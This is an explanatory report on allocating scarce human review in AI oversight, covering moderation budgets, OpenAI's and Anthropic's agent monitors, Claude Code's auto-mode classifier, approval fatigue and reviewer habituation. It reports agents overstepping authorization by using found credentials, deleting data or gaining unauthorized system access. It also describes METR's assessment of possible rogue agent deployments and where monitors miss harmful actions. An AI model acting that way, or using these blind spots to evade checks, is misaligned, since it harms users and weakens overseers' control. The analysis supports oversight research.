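# Triage of Scarce Human Attention in AI Oversight: Labeling, Monitoring and Escalation

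## What is human attention spent on when people oversee AI?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking what AI systems write, decide and do, and correcting or stopping them when they go wrong. These systems include chatbots, the filters that social networks run on users' posts, and agents, which take a goal from a user, plan the steps themselves and carry them out by running commands, editing files or operating other software. All of them handle or produce far more than people can read, so somebody has to choose which cases people review.

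Facebook has far too many posts for people to review them all. From April to June 2023, it had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, according to Lykouris and Weng's *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024). That is four million posts a month for each reviewer, or about a seventh of a second per post in a 160-hour working month. Facebook (2018) reported the same number of reviewers five years earlier. In March 2026, its parent company, Meta, was about to cut back on outside moderators and rely more on AI, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), so the human share will probably shrink further.

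With agents, the cases are fewer but much longer. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a run in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents, producing a log of 7,230 words, perhaps half an hour's reading. Developers still use human review widely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which rely mainly on human evaluation. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%, so a system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it will need.

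The review budget is the number of cases, or hours of reading, that human reviewers can handle in a given period. A triage policy is a rule that decides which cases a person reviews, and in what order.

### Labeling, monitoring and escalation

Labeling means collecting human judgments to train or evaluate a model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, needed such judgments when it built auto mode for its coding agent, Claude Code. In auto mode, a classifier (a second AI model) decides whether the agent may run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test set of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent understood the user's goal but went further than the user had authorized, for instance by using a credential it happened to find. Employees had refused some of these actions when the agent attempted them, and others were discovered only later. The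 labels came too late to undo any of the actions, but they let Anthropic measure how many the classifier would miss, which was 17%. Because that is only about nine misses in 52, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The set is small because an action can be labeled only after an agent has attempted something dangerous in a real session.

A monitor is an automatic system, often itself an AI model, that scores outputs or actions for signs of harm and flags cases that may need human review. OpenAI runs one over the coding agents that its own staff use. According to Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a model reads the agent's actions and internal reasoning after the session ends and sends suspicious cases to people. Because the commands have already run by then, reviewers can start repairs or prevent a repeat, but they can't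 stop the first occurrence.

Escalation passes a particular decision to a person, or to a more senior person. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks risky commands before they run, and when it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user, who then decides before the action takes effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 2026 new sessions on most subscription plans would start in auto mode instead of prompting the user for each command.

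Only early review can prevent mistakes, but it has drawbacks. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that if an agent carries on while it waits for an answer, a refusal may arrive after later steps have already built on the disputed one, whereas if everything stops, one doubtful case holds up a lot of harmless work. Reviewers also have more evidence later. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent that had to compute the average speed of a group of fruit flies used one fly to represent the whole group, and by luck its answer fell within the accepted tolerance. Researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

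### What a review buys

A single human review can serve several purposes. It can stop immediate harm, as when a moderator removes a post or a user refuses a command. The verdict can also serve as a labeled example for improving the model or the monitor. If reviewers choose their cases appropriately, their verdicts can be used to estimate how common harm is, which a company needs to know to judge whether a system is safe enough to keep running. Review can also deter future harm if whoever might cause it knows about the review and cares about the result.

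Taxpayers and people who post on social networks can meet that condition, but it is less clear that an AI model does. A model that keeps no memory between sessions learns from being caught only if its developers add the case to its training, which improves the model rather than deterring it. The prospect of review can still deter people who might misuse the model.

These purposes compete for the same reviewer hours. If reviewers read only the sessions most likely to be harmful, they will stop a good deal of harm. But labeling those sessions will do little to improve the monitor if it already recognizes that kind of session. The proportion of harmful sessions in such a set is also almost useless for estimating the proportion among the rest.

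The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) faces this problem when it chooses which tax returns to audit, because the same audit budget has to bring in revenue and support an accurate estimate of non-compliance among all taxpayers, which informs policy. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson et al., 2022) used the agency's audit data to work on a method aimed at both goals. The selection methods that raised more revenue tended to produce fewer audits that changed nothing on the return. No-change audits take auditors' time without raising revenue, but they are still evidence for the estimate. If the agency avoided such returns and treated the ones it did audit as typical, it would overestimate non-compliance.

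A simulation by Lykouris and Weng illustrates the conflict between stopping harm now and learning for later. They study learning to defer, which means training a system to choose between deciding a case itself and handing it to a person. In the simulation, a platform with one reviewer receives two types of post. Type A posts stay visible for 10,000 time steps, and 50% of them are harmful. Type B posts stay visible for 1,000 time steps, and 95% of them are harmful. The software does not know these percentages at the start and can learn them only from the reviewer's verdicts.

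One rule that Lykouris and Weng tested admits a post to the review queue when the loss that a review could avert outweighs the congestion it would add, and the reviewer always reads next from the longer line. This is sensible for the posts at hand, because a human verdict is most useful on a post that is as likely to be harmful as harmless and has a long lifetime. The rule is adapted from one that they prove near-optimal when the probability of harm for each type of post is already known. But the line of A posts was always longer, and the reviewer did not read a single B post in 100,000 time steps. The software therefore got no labels from which to learn that B posts are nearly always harmful, and it misclassified them throughout. In the model's units, the average loss is 950 from leaving a B post up and 50 from taking it down. A modified rule gave priority to posts whose labels would settle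 how to classify their type, with at most one such post waiting at any time, and it identified B posts as harmful early on.

Lykouris and Weng chose these numbers to show the failure clearly. It fades when B posts stay visible nearly as long as A posts. Their model also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. But the underlying mechanism does not depend on the numbers. A policy that determines which cases get reviewed also determines what anyone can learn, because outcomes are known only for the cases that were reviewed. Statisticians call such data selective labels.

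Four triage policies are the main candidates for spending the budget:

- Uncertainty sampling sends people the cases on which the model is least sure of its answer.
- Risk-weighted flagging sends them the cases with the highest expected harm, which is the probability of harm times its severity times the exposure (how many people or systems it would reach).
- A random audit draws cases by chance with known probabilities, whatever their score.
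- Disagreement routing sends people the cases on which two or more checkers, human or automatic, reach different verdicts.

### Base rates and the length of the queue

People often misjudge how far a review budget goes, and an invented example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. A company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its reviewers can read 500 sessions a day, and they recognize 80% of the harmful ones they read. Of the 100 harmful sessions, 80 look suspicious to the monitor and 20 look ordinary. The monitor flags 72 of the suspicious ones, none of the ordinary-looking ones, and 0.4% of the harmless sessions.

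| Sessions in a day | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, look suspicious | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Harmful, look ordinary | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | about 400 | about 99,500 |
| All | 100,000 | about 472 | about 99,528 |

The base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful before any sorting, is 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. The monitor's detection rate is the share of harmful cases it flags, here 72%, and the reviewers' detection rate is the share of harmful cases they recognize among those they see, here 80%. Reviewers see only the sessions the monitor flags, so on an average day they recognize about 58 of the 100 harmful sessions (100 × 0.72 × 0.80). The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, here 0.4%.

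It is easy to read a false-alarm rate of 0.4% as meaning that 99.6% of flags are right. In fact about 15% are: 72 out of 472. The false-alarm rate is a fraction of the harmless sessions, and there are 999 of those for every harmful one. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the monitor's detection rate and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are real = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With *b* = 0.001, *d* = 0.72 and *f* = 0.004, this gives 0.153. If the agents improved until only 10 sessions a day were harmful, a monitor with the same two error rates would raise about 407 flags a day, of which about 7, or fewer than 2%, would be real. Reviewers would find their queue duller even though the monitor would be no worse than before.

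Even at 15%, the monitor is doing a great deal. Five hundred sessions drawn by lot would contain half a harmful one on average.

The 472 flags just fit within the budget of 500. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, there would be about 1,000 false alarms among 1,071 flags, and reviewers could read fewer than half of the flags. If they read them in no particular order, they would see about 34 harmful sessions and recognize 27, down from 58, even though the monitor's detection rate had not changed. With 72 real flags a day, this budget allows a false-alarm rate of at most about 0.43%. Jarmak therefore treats the size of the queue as part of a monitor's operating point, the setting that trades missed harm against false alarms, and wants designers to convert percentages into an expected number of cases for human review before deployment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends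 setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer in advance, and slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers when the load exceeds it.

The same trade-off occurs in real monitors, such as the two-stage classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode. In Anthropic's tests, the quick first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. Adding a slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first blocks, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If the first stage's 8.5% rate applied to the 99,900 harmless sessions in the example, it would produce nearly 8,500 false alarms for reviewers who can read only 500. In auto mode, though, most false alarms take no human time because the agent tries another approach.

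A false-alarm rate is also of little use for estimating how many people a company needs unless its unit is stated. Anthropic's 0.4% applies to single actions, whereas the example counts whole sessions. If each harmless session contained 100 such actions and the errors were independent, about a third of harmless sessions would include at least one false alarm.

The example holds the reviewers' 80% rate fixed, although people tire as the queue grows. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) accounts for this effect when tuning agent safeguards. With the rate fixed, about 42 harmful sessions a day go unrecognized. Reviewers read about 14 of these and miss the harm, 8 look suspicious but fall short of a flag, and 20 look like ordinary sessions. Reviewers cannot count the 28 unflagged sessions by reading only flagged ones, so Jarmak has them also read a sample of unflagged cases, including kinds on which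 the monitor is likely to fail.

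## How do AI companies decide what a person sees today?

Only OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have published anything about how they monitor the agents their own staff use, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from a 2026 fellowship at GovAI, an AI policy research center. At both companies, an AI model screens the agents' work and selects what people see. In Claude Code, which Anthropic sells to the public, a model now also handles most of the approvals that users once gave by hand.

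### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

The monitor OpenAI described in March 2026 ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of its most powerful models. It received the complete record of each session: everything the agent had seen, every command it had run, and its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). The monitor grades what it finds by severity, and OpenAI said the more severe cases go to a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

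Over five months, OpenAI's monitor processed tens of millions of sessions, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment, such as coherent scheming by an agent. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's Safety Oversight and security incident teams. Many of these came from red-teaming, in which staff provoke bad behavior to test the system.

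A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for someone to read each one carefully. Even if "tens of millions" means only ten million sessions, at most one session in 10,000 produced a moderate alert. The invented monitor in the previous section, with its false-alarm rate of 0.4%, would have raised about 40,000 false alarms on the same ten million. Either OpenAI's monitor is much more accurate, or its threshold for a moderate alert is high. We can't tell which from the number of alerts. That number is also a poor guide to how often the agents misbehave, because OpenAI could halve or double it by changing the threshold.

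As one check on missed cases, OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported through other channels, and that it also found further incidents. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence for outsiders if employees notice only the obvious cases. Reading a sample of sessions that neither the monitor nor an employee had flagged would be a harder test of the monitor.

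OpenAI reports that the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The rest came mainly from custom or local setups. If traffic is spread evenly over sessions, the uncovered 0.1% is 10,000 of the ten million sessions, ten times the number of moderate alerts. People who build unusual setups may well be doing unusual work.

Monitoring coverage looks lower when more than coding traffic is counted. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, examined OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model. It estimated that only about 75% to 94% of their traffic qualified for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI's figure covered coding traffic in March, while METR's covered all agent traffic from the stronger models some months later, so both can be right.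 However, a triage policy based on the monitor's scores can't send a session to a person if the session never reaches the monitor.

Even when a person reviews a flag quickly, the run can continue for hours. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report on an incident in which a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that.

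### Pausing a session while it runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI suspended access, retrained the model and added a monitor that follows the whole session, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to a result that nobody would have approved. If the monitor detects signs that the agent is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit set by the user, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user then inspects the record and may let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

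This makes the user, rather than a safety team, the reviewer. The user knows what the agent was supposed to do, which a safety team has to reconstruct from the record. But the user also wants the job finished and sees only their own sessions, so a central team would more easily notice a pattern that recurs across many users' sessions.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. One miss was a command that would have shut down every process the agent had permission to stop on its machine if it hadn't timed out. A grader who considered what the command could have done, rather than what it did, might have rated it more severe.

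The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious. OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt less and says this did not weaken the protection. Raising a monitor's threshold reduces interruptions but causes more misses, so to achieve both aims OpenAI would have had to make the monitor better at distinguishing real problems from false alarms. OpenAI gives neither a false-alarm rate nor a detection rate, so readers cannot check whether it did.

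### Claude Code's auto mode

In Claude Code, a classifier makes the selection before a command runs, and control returns to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, as the previous section described. Most actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic explains that Claude Code lets the agent read and search files unchecked because neither changes anything. It also lets through edits to files inside the project folder, because version control records every change and the user can inspect and reverse them later. Users can add their own exemptions. The classifier judges the rest: shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, changes to files elsewhere and the launching of further agents.

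The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not read the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve an action it should block, or the output of the agent's tools, since web pages and files can contain planted instructions. When Anthropic added this material back, the classifier did worse on the company's test set of overeager actions.

False alarms alone would rarely bring in a person. At Anthropic's measured rate of 0.4% of harmless actions, twenty false alarms would take about 5,000 such actions on average, and three in a row would almost never happen if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, since an agent blocked on a harmless request will often try something similar. Still, the rule mostly picks out sessions in which the classifier repeatedly blocks the agent. The agent can also ask the user for permission after a single block.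 If the agent is running unattended, Claude Code ends the process when the blocks reach the limit.

A dangerous action that the classifier lets through doesn't count as a block, so it doesn't help trigger a request for human input. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. A user who tells the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user could clarify this in seconds but is never asked. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

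For a few kinds of action, the company does not let the classifier decide. The classifier is never supposed to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, extending its use well beyond Claude Code.

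### Comparing auto mode with manual approval

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode using real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm, and again from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

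Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, and a reader choosing between the two modes needs to know the harm per session of any kind. Invented numbers show how far apart these can be:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |

Here auto mode has the lower percentage but more harmful sessions. This happens whenever the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic does not give the two flagging rates. The pipeline might flag auto mode sessions more often, because auto mode lets the agent work for longer stretches and longer sessions contain more to flag. It might equally flag them less often, in which case the published gap would understate auto mode's advantage.

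Both columns omit harm that the pipeline failed to flag, which is the selective-labels problem again, and the share missing may differ between them. In auto mode, harmful actions get through only if a classifier has already labeled them acceptable. If the safety pipeline has similar weaknesses, it will tend to miss the same actions, and auto mode will look safer than it is. The accuracy of the grading is also uncertain, because a model did it and Anthropic reports no comparison with human graders. People also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the kind of work they gave the agent.

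Anthropic is judging its own product here, and it has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. It reports that among business customers, people who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. It has better evidence than the flagged sessions, including an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers and the classifier judged the same dangerous commands. It also commissioned outside tests, in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran synthetic attacks against the classifier. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. Those attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would likely do unprompted, so the 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

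### Judging a command by its effects

A person who approves commands one at a time usually sees the text of the command, and so does auto mode's classifier. The text may not show what the command will do. For example, a developer may ask an agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent may propose the standard command for doing so. A separate file of build instructions in the project determines what that command deletes, so the same command can remove temporary files in one project and the source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that an approver should see what a command does before deciding whether to allow it.

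The Caper system saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command there with the network switched off, and records which files the command changed, which passwords or keys it read, and which outside addresses it tried to contact. Caper condenses this record into a short report for a second AI model, which compares the effects with what the user asked for. If that model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

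Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 682 coding tasks in which a legitimate request could lead to harm, such as a leaked credential or deleted data. Without any approval step, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 18.8% under five systems that judge by text and 6.7% under Caper. They also built 102 dangerous tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file, and paired each with a harmless task that had the same request and command. With Claude Code's auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper reduced this to 6.9%.

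Auto mode's classifier ran on an OpenAI model in these tests, so the results apply to its design, not to the version Anthropic operates. The researchers wrote the 102 tasks to expose the weakness that Caper addresses, which helps explain why the gap is so much wider on those tasks than on the 682. They ran each task only once per system.

The harmless twins matter most for human attention. When Caper's approving model had the whole conversation but no record of effects, it blocked the command in 61.8% of the twins. With the record, it blocked 1.0%. If every block went to a person, the model would interrupt someone needlessly in 63 of the 102 harmless tasks without the record, and in one with it. When the model instead predicted the effects from the files involved, harm fell to 3.9% of the dangerous tasks, but the model still blocked 61.8% of the twins because a prediction left uncertainty.

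No human reviewers took part, so it is unknown whether people also decide better from effects. The reports would at least be short enough to read, with a median of 0.9 kilobytes, or roughly 150 words, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw record. But a rollback restores only the agent's own workspace. It cannot recall a sent message or undo a change on someone else's server, so Wu and colleagues had to cut off the network.

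### What outsiders can verify

A person recognizes a harmful session only if the monitor receives it and flags it, the flag survives any later filtering, and the reviewer sees the problem. The shares that pass each step multiply, so modest losses at each step can leave most harmful sessions unrecognized. To use invented values, if the monitor receives 90% of harmful sessions and flags 80% of those, 70% of the flags survive filtering, and reviewers see the problem in 80% of the sessions that reach them, people would recognize about 40% of harmful sessions.

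Outsiders know few of the figures in this product. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts. But GovAI points out that later filters can discard a flagged transcript, and Anthropic does not publish how many reach a person. GovAI wants companies to report that number, along with the share of agent activity they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of test attacks that human reviewers then escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. It adds that these figures are useful only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

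Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 raised the company's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months of contractor chats, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* counts at 133 million. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, which it had not covered before. The word "most" is less precise than the percentages GovAI asked for.

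Even a company that decides to look at every case of a certain kind must filter heavily. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where its models had gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during tests. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (1.9%). One person spending a minute on each would have needed more than 70 working years, so Claude reviewed them. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar severity.

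An earlier, narrower search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of those four incidents because it left out a set that also turned out to have had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and the fourth incident was among them. The company's own triage had not found it in the seven months since it happened.

METR has seen more of AI companies' internal monitoring than other outsiders have. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and told it, among other things, how they monitored their agents. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them hard to shut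 down. Each company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, and could redact or anonymize non-public details about itself. METR noted redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

In October 2026, three METR researchers assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked solely from the company's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing. It had engaged the researchers before announcing new arrangements for independent evaluators, so they lacked the access to information promised in that announcement. They expect different terms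 in future. Reviewers with only the company's report can test its reasoning but cannot check its account of the monitoring against the agents' own records.

### What developers choose to check

Software developers who use coding agents also choose what to look at, and their settings and answers record those choices. According to Anthropic's August 2026 figures, Claude Code users approve 97% of its requests to run a command or change a file; an earlier post put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, but the rate alone can't show that, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if that many were harmless and sensible.

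The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting a task. Some of the difference must come from what users are being asked to approve. A user may reject a plan just because they would prefer another design, whereas a request to list the files in a folder gives them little to disagree with. But a plan also lets the user judge the whole task at once, when changing course takes almost no effort, and people evidently do engage with it.

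Many developers no longer approve every command. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and 62% had at some point switched off the prompts or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. The rules that developers write are a crude triage policy because they exempt commands by name. Many cover programs that run code in languages such as Python, and such a command can do almost anything. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules so that the classifier checks these commands.

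At some companies, people now check an agent's work after it is finished. A team at Adobe runs agents in auto mode to build and verify pages on the company's website, and its engineers review the finished pull requests. At Nuro, another customer that Anthropic describes, research agents work overnight and return pull requests by morning. A reviewer can read every line of code that the agent proposes to change in a pull request, but is much less likely to learn from it that the agent used someone else's credential or deleted a file outside the project while working.

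## How does a reviewer's accuracy change as the queue grows?

The fixed 80% detection rate in the invented example leaves out approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person answers more approval requests. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. The resulting harm is harder to measure because someone has to know which requests the reviewer should have refused.

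### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic got around this problem by planting dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a coding environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

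The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%). The classifier behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. The other combinations follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
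| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If a tester had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the number of commands stopped would have risen from 937 to 943. Testers would have added little as a second check because they did worst on the commands that the classifier missed.

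Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can't explain most of the testers' failures, though, since they approved it about 83% of the time even early on.

The 5% rate is probably based on few refusals. If no group's refusal rate was above 17%, the overall rate of 13.6% means that the late group had at most about 300 people, and 5% of 300 is 15. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to plant the command. Testers who clicked quickly would have reached 50 prompts sooner, so the late group may have included more people who were careless from the start. Each tester met only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people and don't show whether any individual's performance declined.

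The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in the test environment could do damage. A developer with a live database has more reason to read the prompt. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands they refused, so it is unclear whether the few who blocked the planted command recognized it as harmful or were just quick to refuse.

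Anthropic sells the product that performed better. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, accepted that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about resisting planted instructions.

### Do fewer or clearer prompts help?

People have done much better in other experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry each approved or denied 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants blocked 59.6% of these. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), volunteers each received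 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Those who saw an ordinary approval prompt blocked 45% of the unsafe ones.

In both studies, harmful requests were common and judging them was the participants' main task. Anthropic's testers encountered one per session, while working on something else. The participants and requests also differed, so rarity may explain only part of the gap.

Reviewers who get fewer harmless requests don't automatically judge the harmful ones more carefully. In Yan's study, the group that answered all 18 prompts approved 40% of the overreaching actions. For a second group of 44 people, an AI model approved eight actions that it judged safe, which left ten prompts to answer. These people approved 46% of the overreaching actions. A third group, of 35, wrote standing rules in advance and then answered 11 prompts on average. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions that reached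 them. Fewer prompts might still help over a full working day, since participants spent only about two minutes on their decisions, which is hardly long enough to get tired.

Clearer prompts had more effect. When Hossain and colleagues added the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a log of what the agent had done, approvals of unsafe requests fell from 55% to 32.5%. Arranging the same facts around the consequence of the action lowered the rate to 24.2%, although with 20 people per group this further drop could be due to chance.

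However, the median decision took 33 seconds with the best prompt and 16 with the ordinary one. At those speeds, a reviewer could answer about 108 of the best prompts an hour, or about 221 of the ordinary ones. With half of the requests unsafe, that reviewer would block about 41 unsafe requests an hour with the best prompt and 50 with the ordinary one. The ordinary prompt would therefore prevent slightly more harm per hour if the queue is too long to finish and unread requests go ahead. If reviewers can finish the queue, the best prompt is clearly better.

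Some people respond to a long run of prompts by turning them off. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, for example by deleting or leaking them. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of these. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had not shown what the command would do (a few reports involved both). The counts don't measure how risky it is to turn prompts off, because nobody knows how many such sessions went well. But experiments on how carefully people answer prompts, like Anthropic's, leave out people who have turned them off.

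### Reviewers who get used to agents

Tiredness passes after a rest, but reviewers may also change over months as they get used to an agent's work. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews of pull requests written by coding agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. The 400 reviewers had each reviewed at least ten of these for open-source projects during seven months of 2025. Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and compared the earliest tenth with the latest:

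| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points between these extremes, and comments fell by 22%. Approvals also rose by 6.7 points from the first half of each person's reviews to the second, with 52% of reviewers becoming more approving and 28% becoming less so.

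Yu and colleagues favor habituation, in which reviewers look less closely after a run of good experiences. Another possible explanation is that the agents improved and reviewers had good reason to trust them more. Yu and colleagues argue that justified trust would raise approvals without making people inspect the code less closely, and they take the drop in comments as a sign of less inspection. But people mostly comment on faults, so better code would attract fewer comments even from someone who read every line. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most, but this is weak evidence of habituation for the same reason.

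Reviewers probably did not become more lenient in general, because approvals of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Approvals of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. Habituation could explain this pattern, but so could improvements in the agents. Developers could also have given agents more of the easy jobs and kept the hard ones, although the agents' median pull request did not get shorter, which counts slightly against that explanation.

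The evidence on timing gives habituation more support. If the agents' progress had driven the change, approvals should have tracked the date, but Yu and colleagues found that they tracked each reviewer's experience more closely. The two are hard to separate, though, because each reviewer gains experience as time passes and the median reviewer supplied only 17 reviews. Experience could also improve the code itself, because developers who have used an agent for months learn which jobs to give it.

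The median wait between opening a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This suggests a growing backlog, but it doesn't measure how carefully reviewers read the code.

Counting the faults in approved code would help decide between the two explanations, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality. They recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many agent pull requests. That makes sense if reviewers are habituating, but if they are instead learning where a particular agent goes wrong, rotation would waste what they have learned.

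Claude Code usage figures suggest that experienced users supervise differently from new ones. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a blog summary of Anthropic's data, puts the share of full automatic approval at about 20% among new users and over 40% among experienced ones. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns rather than 5%. Part of that difference probably arises because users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer object by refusing one.

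### Why people miss rare targets

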